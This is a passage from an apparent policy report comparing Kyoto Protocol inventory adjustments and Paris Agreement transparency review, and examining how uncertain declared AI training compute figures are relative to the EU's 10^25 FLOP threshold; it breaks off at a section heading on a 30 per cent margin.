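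But the branch saw only the disputes that hadn't been settled earlier. If reviewers pointed out that a government had left out a large source, the government could revise its estimate or accept the adjustment, and the case would never reach the branch. By September 2013, the branch had heard only one disagreement over adjustments. That count doesn't include any large errors that reviewers found and governments corrected without a dispute.

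## Do conservative defaults make parties report better?

The threat of an adjustment may also have led governments to report better. The idea that an unwelcome default can make people disclose what they know comes from contract law.

### Penalty defaults

When a contract leaves a question open and the two sides disagree about it, a court has to supply the missing term. The usual advice was to choose the term that most people would have agreed to. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that a court should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed side dislikes, which they called a penalty default. The informed side can avoid it by disclosing what it knows and agreeing on a different term.

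One of their examples is Hadley v Baxendale, an 1854 English case. A mill's crankshaft broke, the carrier delivered it to the engineers several days late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because, in its view, nobody had warned him that a delay would stop the mill. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

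The legal scholar Barry Adler later objected that such a customer may still keep quiet, because the carrier will charge him more once it knows the risk, and until then other customers subsidise him. Ayres and Gertner accepted the point but replied that it gave courts no reason to go back to using the term most people would want as the default.

Kyoto's adjustments had a similar structure, in that a government knew more about its emissions than a visiting team did and could avoid the conservative figure by producing proper records. However, the rule in Hadley gives the customers with the most at stake a reason to speak, and they are the ones the carrier needs to hear from. Kyoto's default gave that reason to the countries with low emissions, because they were the ones who lost by it.

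### Who stays silent

Neither Ayres and Gertner nor Kyoto's negotiators wrote down the following model, but it shows what the difference can cost. Let x be a country's true emissions from some source, which the country knows and the reviewers do not. Let d be the figure that goes into the accounts if the country documents nothing, and c the cost of documenting, converted into tonnes at the price of an allowance. The country documents its emissions only if

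x + c < d

Suppose the reviewers' central estimate is 100 and the category is in Kyoto's most uncertain band, so the default is 137. Suppose also that documenting emissions costs a country as much as 10 extra units of emissions. A country that emitted 80 documents its emissions, because its total of 90 is less than 137. A country that emitted 160 would face a total of 170 if it documented them, so it accepts the default and saves 33.

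If 100 countries had emissions that followed the log-normal distribution behind Kyoto's factors, about 70 of them would document their emissions. The other 30 would have emitted 177 on average, but the accounts would record the default of 137 for each. The total for all 100 countries would then be about 11 per cent too low. If no country documented its emissions, the same default would make the total 23 per cent too high.

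About 82 per cent of the countries that choose not to report emitted more than 137, compared with a quarter of all countries.

### What would bring in the high emitters

One remedy is to raise the default. Another is to add a separate sanction, s, for failing to document, so that a country documents if x + c < d + s. The table compares the two remedies for the same 100 countries.

| Rule | A country documents if it emitted less than | Share that documents | Average emissions of the rest | Figure in the accounts for the rest |
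|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 137, no sanction | 127 | 70% | 177 | 137 |
| Default of 137, sanction worth 40 | 167 | 86% | 216 | 137 |
| Default of 250, no sanction | 240 | 97% | 292 | 250 |

A default of 250, the top of the 95 per cent range, gets nearly every country to report, but it is harsh on one that emitted 100 and lost its records in a flood. A sanction can be reduced or waived because of the flood, but someone then has to judge whether the excuse is true.

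The third possibility is a duty to report. In the model, this duty matters only if breaking it makes a country worse off. In practice, it also lets reviewers object to a blank entry without first showing that the country gained by leaving it blank.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries had to report every year and could lose the right to trade emissions if their inventories needed large or repeated adjustments. But a small gap in a country's inventory brought almost no penalty. Slovakia's fourteen adjustments used 1.6 of the 20 percentage points it was allowed.

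Reviewers could also have drawn conclusions about a country's emissions from its silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers in 1981, that such inferences can lead everyone to disclose. Suppose reviewers realised that the silent countries emitted 177 on average and raised the default to 177. Countries with emissions of up to 167 would then document them, the rest would average 216, and reviewers could raise the default again. With a documentation cost of only 10, this would continue until every country had documented its emissions. Kyoto's fixed table ruled this out, apart from the rare exceptions that teams could make under paragraph 57.

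The chance of detection may matter more than any of these. If reviewers overlook half of all gaps, the accounts would record an average of 68.5 for a country that does not report, and only about 13 per cent of countries would document their emissions. Reviewers can easily spot blank entries but would struggle to notice a source that a government leaves out of a larger total.

The model also assumes that governments know their emissions before they document them, but often they don't. A government with no information of its own would expect emissions of about 112, the average of the distribution. It would spend up to about 25 on a study if it had to publish the result. If it could withhold a bad result, it would spend up to 38, because it would use the study only when the result was below 137. A duty to publish therefore prevents selective reporting but makes studies slightly less attractive.

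An AI developer facing a single threshold would have different incentives. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and its model used 3 × 10^25, a default of 1.2 × 10^25 would not benefit the developer, because the same duties apply at both figures. Any default above the threshold is enough to remove the advantage of not reporting.

### Did reporting under Kyoto improve?

The most direct test would be to count how many problems reviewers raised, how many of those the government fixed by revising its estimate, and how many ended in an adjustment. Nobody appears to have published these totals. The Compliance Committee's annual report for 2012 (UNFCCC) lists review reports on the 2011 submissions of 36 Parties, and only Slovakia's contained a disagreement over adjustments. The other 35 Parties may have fixed their problems because they feared an adjustment, accepted adjustments without protest, had lenient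 reviewers, or had little to fix.

A second test is whether the figures changed. In *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, Pulles (2016) compared the estimates of 2008 emissions in the five inventories that industrialised countries submitted from 2010 to 2014. Leaving out forests and land use, he found that most changes from one submission to the next were between 0.03 and 3 per cent of a sector's emissions. Decreases were about as common as increases, and the changes were generally no larger than the uncertainties the countries themselves reported, so he could not distinguish them from random variation.

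Pulles also surveyed reviewers and secretariat staff about their workload, and 46 of about 200 replied. From their answers, he estimated that a centralised review took 83 working days per country, that an in-country review took 150, and that reviewing all countries took about 4,000 working days a year. He compares this to cracking a nut with a sledgehammer. He still credits the reviews with making inventories more transparent and complete, giving governments confidence in each other's figures and deterring cheating.

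Pulles's strongest evidence is the balance between increases and decreases. If fear of a conservative default had made countries report emissions they had been hiding during these years, increases should have been more common. But Pulles could not observe what countries would have submitted in 2010 if they had not expected a review. Most had set up their national systems by 2007, and the adjustment rules were already public. A government that corrected its figures before the first submission would show no improvement in his data.

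His comparison with the uncertainty range is less convincing. Kyoto's accounts used central estimates, so a country that raised an annual estimate of 500 million tonnes by 1 per cent needed allowances for another 5 million tonnes a year. A correction that is small compared with the uncertainty can also make the estimate better, for example by adding farms that a survey missed.

The changes were much larger for forests and land use. Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each reported in some submissions that their land had emitted carbon in 2008 and in others that it had absorbed carbon. Successive review teams accepted these reversals. Pulles suspects that the IPCC's methods for land were underdeveloped or that experts interpreted them differently. Penalizing departures from the guidance does little good if competent people disagree about what it requires.

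People who worked on the reviews were more positive about them. In *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) write that they saw "material improvements" in the quality of countries' reporting as a direct result of review. Pulles is a co-author, and the two claims are compatible because a country can document an estimate much better without changing it. Experts consulted by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also called the inventory reviews rigorous and said the feedback from them helped countries improve.

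Hanle and colleagues also credit the "technical analysis" of developing countries' reports, in which experts comment on a report but cannot adjust it, with improving reporting. If they are right, feedback can improve reporting without any penalty. But all these judgements come from experts on the process, many of whom had helped to build it.

Developing countries also provide a rough comparison group, since they compiled inventories but never faced Kyoto adjustments. White (2024), in *National GHG inventory capacity in developing countries*, scored 369 inventories from 133 of them. Between 1997 and 2019, about half the countries improved both the quality of their inventories and their capacity to produce them, so improvement was possible without the threat of adjustments. A lack of money and trained staff may have held the others back more than the absence of a penalty did. These scores can't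 show how much the threat helped, because there are no matching scores for the industrialised countries that faced it.

### What else changed at the same time

Even if inventories in Kyoto countries improved faster, adjustments would be only one possible reason. Most of the countries with targets were members of the European Union, which had its own checks. A 2004 EU decision required member states to send their figures to the European Commission in January, three months before the UN deadline, and EU experts looked for errors. From 2005, the EU's emissions trading system also gave inventory compilers verified figures for thousands of power stations and factories. A compiler who had estimated a cement industry's emissions, for example, could now add up the reports from its plants.

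Kyoto itself introduced several changes at once. Countries had to set up national systems, which gave many inventory agencies a legal mandate and a budget. Reviewers had to take courses, and many then compiled their own countries' inventories. According to UNFCCC (2021), the same funds support inventory reviews, some of the reviewers' training and the meetings of lead reviewers, so years with more money for reviews may also have had more training. Governments also had to maintain their national systems to keep their right to trade, whether or not they feared an adjustment.

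Comparing countries could help to separate these causes. The United States never joined Kyoto, so expert teams reviewed its inventory under the parent convention but could not adjust it. If the threat of adjustment mattered, American figures should have improved more slowly than those of a Kyoto party such as Japan. Pulles had the data for both countries but analysed all the industrialised countries together. A comparison between categories would be hard to interpret. Countries should have worked harder on categories with a factor of 1.37 than on those with 1.02, but the categories with the higher factor also had the most room for improvement.

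Two disputes offer limited evidence that parties report better when they stand to lose from adjustments. Slovakia finally explained its transport model when nine adjustments were about to take effect, though its right to trade was also at stake in the same proceedings. Kazakhstan, which had little to lose from adjustments, left the gap in its coal figures unresolved. The evidence is stronger for expert review with detailed feedback than for the conservative factor.

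### Should uncertainty itself carry a penalty?

Kyoto's factor applied only to missing or faulty estimates. Some analysts wanted to raise every country's reported emissions in line with their uncertainty, to give governments a reason to measure more precisely.

In *Practical Policy Applications of Uncertainty Analysis for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, Gillenwater, Sussman and Cohen (2007) calculate how much a country would have to add to its reported emissions to account for uncertainty. If governments wanted to be 90 per cent confident that a country's true emissions were no more than 10 per cent above its commitment, a country whose inventory is uncertain by 50 per cent would have to add 20 per cent. At an uncertainty of 20 per cent, it would add only 3 per cent.

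A country that reported an uncertainty of 20 per cent when its honest estimate was 50 would therefore reduce its adjustment by an amount equal to 17 per cent of its reported emissions, without improving its measurements. Gillenwater and colleagues warn that governments could manipulate their uncertainty estimates like this, because the estimates depend on expert judgements that outsiders can't easily verify. Countries whose experts were frank about their uncertainty would face larger adjustments.

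Honest experts can be badly wrong too. In the United States, experts once put the uncertainty of the estimate for methane from manure at ±15 per cent. The next year, compilers improved the method and corrected some of the data, and the estimate changed by 60 per cent. Countries' stated uncertainties for nitrous oxide varied by a factor of about a hundred, and Gillenwater and colleagues cite research that attributes much of this variation to the experts' judgement.

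A government would gain nothing by stating a narrow range if the factor were fixed by category, as it was under Kyoto. Gillenwater and colleagues agree that uniform factors avoid some of the gaming and are cheaper to administer. But they object that Kyoto's adjustments were too rare to do much for the environment, and that the decision to make one was subjective and open to political influence. They add that the factors had no clearly stated environmental goal, so nobody could tell whether they were cost-effective.

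The reply answers the objection about understated uncertainty, but in the disclosure model a government can still game the system by choosing which emissions to leave undocumented. It also gets no reward for narrowing the uncertainty of an estimate that reviewers already accept.

Uncertain emission cuts should not necessarily count for less than certain ones. In American schemes for trading water pollution, they do count for less. A sewage works may have to buy three or four pounds of nitrogen reductions from farms to offset one pound of its own, because the effect of changes on a farm is hard to predict. But Gillenwater and colleagues show that uncertain cuts can count for more if the aim is to keep down the highest plausible total. Suppose two countries may each emit 100 tonnes, and their inventories are uncertain by 40 and 50 per cent. Each tonne that the second country cuts could then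 offset 1.11 tonnes in the first, because the emissions it removes are more uncertain. This works only if the stated uncertainties are reliable. If they are not, the paper suggests never letting a tonne count for more than one.

### Three other schemes

Forest carbon schemes often base the penalty on a country's own uncertainty estimate. In *Applying the conservativeness principle to REDD* (2008), Giacomo Grassi and colleagues proposed applying Kyoto's idea to payments for reduced deforestation, so that a country that could not produce complete and accurate estimates would get credit for a deliberately low figure. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, a fund run by the World Bank, later adopted a sliding scale that sets aside 4 per cent of a country's emission reductions if their uncertainty is between 15 and 30 per cent, and 8 per cent if it is between 30 and 60 per cent. A country with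 a million tonnes of reductions therefore keeps 40,000 more tonnes if it reports an uncertainty of 29 per cent instead of 31. Outside auditors check the calculation, but they face the same difficulty with expert judgement.

The Clean Development Mechanism, which credited projects in developing countries, also used fixed defaults. A landfill project that burned methane in an enclosed flare could assume that the flare destroyed 90 per cent of it, or measure the real share. If a project sent 1,000 tonnes of methane a year to a flare that destroyed 99 per cent, measurement would add 90 tonnes to its claim, or 2,250 credits if each tonne of methane counted as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A project of the same size whose flare destroyed only 85 per cent would keep the default and receive credit for 50 tonnes that it had not destroyed. The rules limited this over-crediting by withdrawing the default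 if the flare ran too cool or outside the manufacturer's specifications.

The EU's emissions trading system has the strictest version. If a plant's chimney monitor fails for an hour, the operator must fill the gap with the average concentration plus two standard deviations. For an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, that is 120, which is close to the 98th percentile if the readings follow a bell curve. Operators must also by law submit a verified report every year. If one doesn't, the national authority makes its own conservative estimate, and the operator cannot transfer allowances until a verifier has approved its report. An operator that then surrenders too few allowances is fined at least 100 euros for each tonne not covered and still owes the allowances.

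## Why does the Paris Agreement have no inventory adjustments?

The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in 2015, took over from Kyoto when the second commitment period ended in 2020. Its reviewers can tell a country that an estimate is too low, but they cannot put their own number in its place. They have no table of conservativeness factors, and the Agreement's compliance committee cannot suspend anyone over a bad inventory. (The "corresponding adjustments" in Article 6 of the Agreement are unrelated. They prevent two countries that trade an emission cut from both counting it.)

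### From report to committee

Article 13 of the Agreement creates a "transparency framework". The detailed rules are in decision 18/CMA.1, which the Parties adopted in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018. Each country submits a biennial transparency report, which includes an inventory, an account of progress towards the country's climate target and, for developed countries, a record of the support they gave to poorer ones. The least developed countries and small island states, 75 Parties in all, may report when they choose.

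A team of experts reviews the report. The country then goes through a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which other governments send written questions and the country presents its results at a working session.

Article 15 sets up a twelve-member committee that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It can open a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit a climate target or a mandatory report, or does not take part in the multilateral session. It can then talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, and recommend a plan. Its harshest measure is to publish a finding of fact, for example that a report is missing. C2ES, an American climate think tank, contrasts this with Kyoto's compliance system, which could impose penalties.

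### What reviewers may and may not do

Under decision 18/CMA.1, reviewers check whether a country's report follows the reporting rules, consider the country's progress towards its target and any support it provided, and point out what it could improve. They also help developing countries identify where they lack capacity. They may not make political judgements, or assess whether a country's target, its domestic policies or its financial support are good enough.

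The team makes a "recommendation" when a country has not met a mandatory reporting requirement, and an "encouragement" when it has not met a weaker one. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) gives examples of both. A country that leaves out the standard inventory tables gets a recommendation to submit them. A country that does not estimate the effect of its climate policies in the required table also gets a recommendation, unless it is a developing country that has claimed flexibility on that point, in which case it gets only an encouragement.

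Flexibility is available to developing countries that need it because of limited capacity, and each country decides for itself whether it needs it. The country must name the constraint and estimate when it will overcome it, but reviewers may not question either the claim or the date.

Some of these concessions affect the inventory. A country may describe its uncertainties in words if it cannot calculate them, and it may stop adding key categories once they cover 85 per cent of total emissions instead of 95. In the invented country, energy and soils make up 90 per cent, so waste would no longer be a key category by level. Other concessions affect the review. According to the UNFCCC, a country that needs flexibility can have a centralised review instead of a visit, and gets three months instead of one to comment on the draft report.

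The lead reviewers interpret their mandate narrowly. Many countries have promised a deeper emissions cut if they receive foreign money or technology. Review teams are not supposed to judge whether that condition has been met. They ask the government, and if it says the condition was only partly met, they normally do not assess progress towards the deeper cut.

Kyoto reviewers could have added the invented country's missing pipeline leaks to its accounts, and the country would have lost the right to trade as a result. A Paris team can only recommend that the next report include the leaks. Until then, the total stays at 1,000 units. If the next report leaves them out again, the next team can repeat the recommendation.

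The committee could eventually take up such a case as a "significant and persistent" inconsistency with the reporting rules, but only if the country consents. It can open a case about a missing report without consent. A government that submits a poor inventory can therefore refuse a discussion it would have to accept if it had submitted nothing.

### What the record explains

Neither the Agreement nor decision 18/CMA.1 gives a reason for leaving out adjustments, but the wording and its history show some of what the negotiators wanted.

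Article 13 requires negotiators to build on the transparency arrangements under the UN climate convention, which reviewers had used for American inventories. Those arrangements had never included adjustments, so the negotiators had none to abolish.

Article 13 also requires the framework to operate in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". Most of this wording dates from an argument between the United States and China. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, the Americans wanted outside checks on China's emission cuts, and the Chinese resisted. The compromise was a process of "international consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. A year later, in Cancún, governments added that it should be non-intrusive and non-punitive. The process covered only developing countries, but the Paris Agreement applied nearly the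 same words to all countries. A review that let foreign experts overwrite a government's official figure would be hard to describe as non-intrusive.

Adjustments would also have served little purpose because of the targets' legal status. Under Article 4, a country must prepare and submit a target that it "intends to achieve" and take domestic measures towards it, but it does not break the treaty if it misses the target.

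The United States had insisted that emissions targets not be legally binding. On the last day of the Paris conference, American negotiators noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" have economy-wide targets, where they had expected "should". The organisers treated the word as a drafting error and changed it. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval, and in 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited the emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing ones.

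Countries also choose what kind of target to set. Suppose one promises to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 40 per cent, and reports a cut of 42 per cent. If reviewers added 5 per cent to its latest emissions, the cut would be 39.1 per cent, and the country would miss its target. It would have needed allowances for the extra tonnes under Kyoto, but under Paris it would hold no allowances and would have broken no rule, so the correction would affect only its reputation.

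This explains why there is no conservativeness factor better than it explains why reviewers supply no replacement figure at all. Conservative figures are useful when somebody gains from a low number, but reviewers could still have published central estimates. Governments take stock of the world's progress every five years, and a reasonable estimate of a missing source would help them more than a blank. The objection to intrusion seems to be the main reason reviewers don't provide one.

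### Did weaker review bring in more countries?

The usual explanation is that governments accepted less strict rules to get more countries to take part. The history of the Kyoto Protocol makes this plausible. China and India had no targets under the protocol, the United States never joined, and Canada withdrew. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no targets for the second period, which covered only about a seventh of the world's emissions.

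The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argued in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016) that legal force can be "a double-edged sword" if it makes states stay away or promise less. He thought transparency and precise commitments could also influence governments. Many negotiators seem to have agreed. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) reports that in 2015 many Parties saw transparency as a key means of accountability and made it one of their top priorities.

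But these departures from Kyoto were about the targets. The Senate objected to limits that left out developing countries and might harm the American economy. Canada was far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011, and its environment minister said staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Neither objected mainly to reviewers replacing inventory figures. Governments that disliked a binding target had reason to dislike adjustments too, because adjustments made the target harder to evade, but a government that had accepted the target might well have accepted adjustments. The argument at Copenhagen is better evidence that some governments objected to strict review in itself.

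Some countries' limited capacity to compile inventories is another possible reason. Most of the countries subject to Kyoto's adjustments had been compiling inventories for years. Under Paris, reviewers would have had to calculate replacement figures for countries with very little data, mostly from the IPCC's global default values. The results might have reflected those defaults more than the countries' actual emissions.

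### The first round of reports

The first transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. About 90 countries met the deadline, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. The next table counts the countries that had to report but had not yet submitted everything required. Its figures come from the committee's records, mainly the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) and *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

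| Committee meeting | Countries with something missing |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 33 |
| October 2025 | 28 |
| March 2026 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 14 |

In April 2025, three months after the deadline, 30 of the 37 countries had sent no inventory. They made up a quarter of the 120 countries that had to report. Kyoto's six-week limit on lateness, applied to the first Paris round, would have suspended all 30 before anyone had reviewed a figure.

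By July 2026, 105 of the 119 countries required to report had done so, as had 28 of the 75 for which reporting was optional. The required group had shrunk by one because the United States had left the Agreement. By the end of October, 137 Parties had submitted reports, covering about 85 per cent of global emissions, according to *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM.

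The reviews took longer. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports that more than 300 experts took part in the 50 reviews completed in 2024 and 2025. By 10 July 2026, teams had conducted 84 reviews, about three-fifths of the number of reports submitted. Only 49 countries had taken part in the multilateral sessions, and another 37 were due to do so in November, which would leave 108 that had not. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so many governments will have to write them before anyone has reviewed their first.

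The committee can also hardly show that a problem is persistent after only one round of reviews. It considered 43 final review reports at its July meeting, but it had still not agreed on what counts as "significant and persistent". Kyoto's negotiators had settled the equivalent question in advance by setting fixed percentages.

The quality of the inventories is difficult to judge. The secretariat's database of problems found by reviewers is for internal use, so an outsider would have to go through the review reports one by one. In their May 2026 conclusions, the lead reviewers noted some recurring problems. Some countries left out required tables, sent them too late for the review or used the wrong format. Others reported on indicators unrelated to their targets. These are problems of presentation, and they don't show much about how many tonnes of emissions were missing.

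### What happened to countries that sent nothing

In April 2025, the committee opened 208 cases, against all 37 countries with missing reports and 171 that had not submitted new climate targets. It could not extend the deadlines, but it wrote to the governments to ask what was delaying them.

According to the UNFCCC, the governments that answered mentioned late or insufficient funding, missing data, staff turnover, slow approval procedures and armed conflict. Some had no fully working inventory system. By October 2025, the committee had consulted four governments, and did so online because it had no money to meet in person. More than 45 countries had not replied.

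Most of the cases have since closed, but in July 2026, 14 cases over reports and 45 over targets were still open. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) attributes the new submissions to the committee's work. That may be partly true, but many governments were already preparing reports or targets when the first letter arrived, and there is no comparison group of governments that weren't sent letters.

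Twelve countries had still not answered by July 2026, and the committee's members could not agree on whether to name them. They eventually named three, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, in the annual report for 2026. UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, relaying Climate Home News, reports that the committee wanted to encourage them to engage and invited them to a meeting in early 2027. (NDCs, or nationally determined contributions, are the climate targets.)

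The Congo and Senegal are among the least developed countries, so they did not have to submit transparency reports by the deadline. Of the three, only North Korea had failed to submit a mandatory inventory. The committee publicly named all three because they had ignored its letters. It has not named a country just for submitting a bad inventory.

### The United States leaves

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, first from November 2020 to February 2021 and again in January 2026, after President Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025. The country therefore does not have to submit a second transparency report under the agreement.

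The United States submitted its first biennial transparency report under the Paris Agreement in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Industrialised countries must also submit an inventory under the UN climate convention every year, and the United States missed the April 2025 deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency had already compiled the inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request and published it. Whether the government has resumed official submissions is unclear. In January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention as well. Once that takes effect, a year after formal notice, no climate treaty would require the United States to submit an inventory.

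In July 2026, after the second US withdrawal, the committee was concerned that the public registry still labelled as "active" some targets of countries that were no longer Parties. This seems to describe only the United States.

The United States left the Paris Agreement even though the agreement's system is facilitative and has no penalties, which weakens the claim that strictness drives countries away. A government that objects to international climate commitments may leave even if experts review its inventory gently. But the other 194 Parties stayed, and all of them still had a current climate target in July.

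### A weaker check, or the price of membership?

Paris is a weaker check on a single country's figures than Kyoto. Kazakhstan's missing coal amounted to 9 per cent of its submitted emissions in 2014. Paris reviewers who found a similar gap could describe it and recommend a correction, but the government could submit the same total again and remain in the treaty, with no legal consequence for the number.

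It is uncertain how much accuracy is lost without adjustments. Expert feedback seems to have improved many inventories without a penalty, and there is little evidence that Kyoto's conservative factor improved them much further. The Paris Agreement also extends review to countries that Kyoto's adjustments never covered. For estimating global emissions, a reviewed inventory from India with some gaps is probably more useful than a slightly more accurate one from Slovakia.

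High reporting rates can make a treaty look more effective than it is, though. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than they would have done anyway. By that reasoning, the 105 complete sets of reports show that most governments will publish an inventory, but not what they would report if an extra tonne had consequences for them.

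The Parties must review the transparency rules by 2028, and could then set clearer deadlines or define persistent errors. Adding adjustments would be much harder, because the Agreement itself requires the system to be non-intrusive and non-punitive.

EU members accept corrections to their emissions inventories under EU law that they do not accept under the Paris Agreement. EU law gives each member state a binding limit for emissions from sectors such as transport, buildings and farming, divided into yearly amounts. When EU experts review the inventories used to check those limits, they can calculate "technical corrections". The same governments send inventories for the same years to the UN, where reviewers can only make recommendations. The binding limit is an important difference, but the EU also has courts, a shared budget and decades of cooperation, so a limit alone might not be enough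 to make corrections acceptable elsewhere.

A treaty with adjustments, whether of emissions or training compute, therefore needs a binding limit that the adjusted figures count against. Its members also have to agree to the reviewers' power before a dispute arises, and they have to value membership more than the freedom to report their own figures.

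## How uncertain is a declared training compute figure?

Anyone who wants reviewers to correct compute declarations needs to know how far off an honest declaration can be. Part of the error is measurement error, which a developer could state as a range, as compilers of greenhouse gas inventories do. The rest comes from disagreement over which computation to count, and better measurement would not resolve it.

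### Counting from the model's design

One way to estimate training compute from a model's design is 6 × parameters × tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the "forward pass", the model uses its parameters to predict the next token, and each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The "backward pass" then works out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more.

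The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all 600 billion parameters by mistake would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times as much.

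The formula also leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with text length. Erben and colleagues compared the simple formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed one 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is about 6 per cent too low. The gap is small partly because only about 5 per cent of the training used very long texts, of 131,000 tokens.

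A 6 per cent gap does not affect whether a model at four times the threshold is over it. But with the same gap, a model that comes to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula would come to about 1.015 × 10^25 by the detailed one, which would put it over the threshold. Leaving out attention can only lower the total, so the gap is a bias, and a developer should correct it before stating a range.

The European Commission accepts the simple formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, if the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. This condition is supposed to ensure that attention adds a negligible amount of compute, but almost every dense model meets it. For an input of 131,000 tokens, a model needs many more than 11,000 parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion.

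### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. Developers know how many chips they used and for how long. Breakdowns hardly affect the result. While Meta was training Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.

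Utilisation is much harder to guess from outside, and is typically between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. A 30-day run on 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second would total 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and 1.5 × 10^25 at 60 per cent. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the dates still couldn't tell whether the model was above the threshold.

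Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, but it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but looked up the 16-bit peak would therefore declare half the true figure. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, regardless of precision. Erben and colleagues agree with this approach because, for the same number of operations, precision makes little difference to what a model can do.

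Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second, which makes the hardware formula depend on the design formula. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 17.1 trillion tokens in the run above. The design formula gives 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed gives a utilisation of 40 per cent. If the developer then puts 40 per cent into the hardware formula, it gets 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP again. The matching figures don't give a reviewer an independent check, because the second is calculated from the first.

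Counters on the chips would be a better check, but they record some operations that the Commission leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If a run recalculates every forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The counters would then show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model whose declared figure should be 9 × 10^24.

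### When the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues used data on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to apply both methods. On average, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier research they cite found a difference of at most a factor of two, but given that standard deviation, the estimates for a few of the 23 models probably differed by more.

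The comparison used public information, and a developer with complete logs should be able to estimate compute more accurately. But the models compared were the ones with the best disclosure.

One of the Commission's own worked examples may contain a larger gap. For a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50 per cent utilisation. The model has only about a billion parameters, so by the design formula it would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute. None of the other language models in the examples trained on more than 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 17 per cent. Either the assumed 50 per cent is much too high or the chip-hours include work that the formula leaves out, such as running a second model to help train this one.

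To reduce the effect of such gaps, Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators average them. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in the main text but the harmonic mean in the annex, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. If the estimates were 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean 9.6 × 10^24. The model would then have systemic-risk duties only if regulators used the geometric mean.

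They also suggest that a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. That is far too loose for models near the threshold, where a developer only has to understate its compute by a few per cent to fall below it. But a much stricter test would flag honest developers, since a gap of a factor of two can arise in good faith.

### Estimates by outsiders

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from partial information. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100 chips. The Commission assumes that an A100 peaks at 300 trillion operations per second. Erben and colleagues write that large training runs usually take two to four months. With these figures and a utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, the total could be between 7.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This sixfold range includes the threshold,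 even with the reported number of chips treated as exact.

According to The Stack, when the EU guidelines came out, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that were possibly above it. The Commission uses this threshold as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose at all. Outsiders therefore could not say with confidence whether almost two-fifths of the candidates exceeded it.

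Test results can also hint at a model's training compute, because models trained with more compute usually perform better. But extra training that took about 2 per cent of the original compute raised one 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent. An estimate of its compute based on the new score would have been far too high.

### The 30 per cent margin

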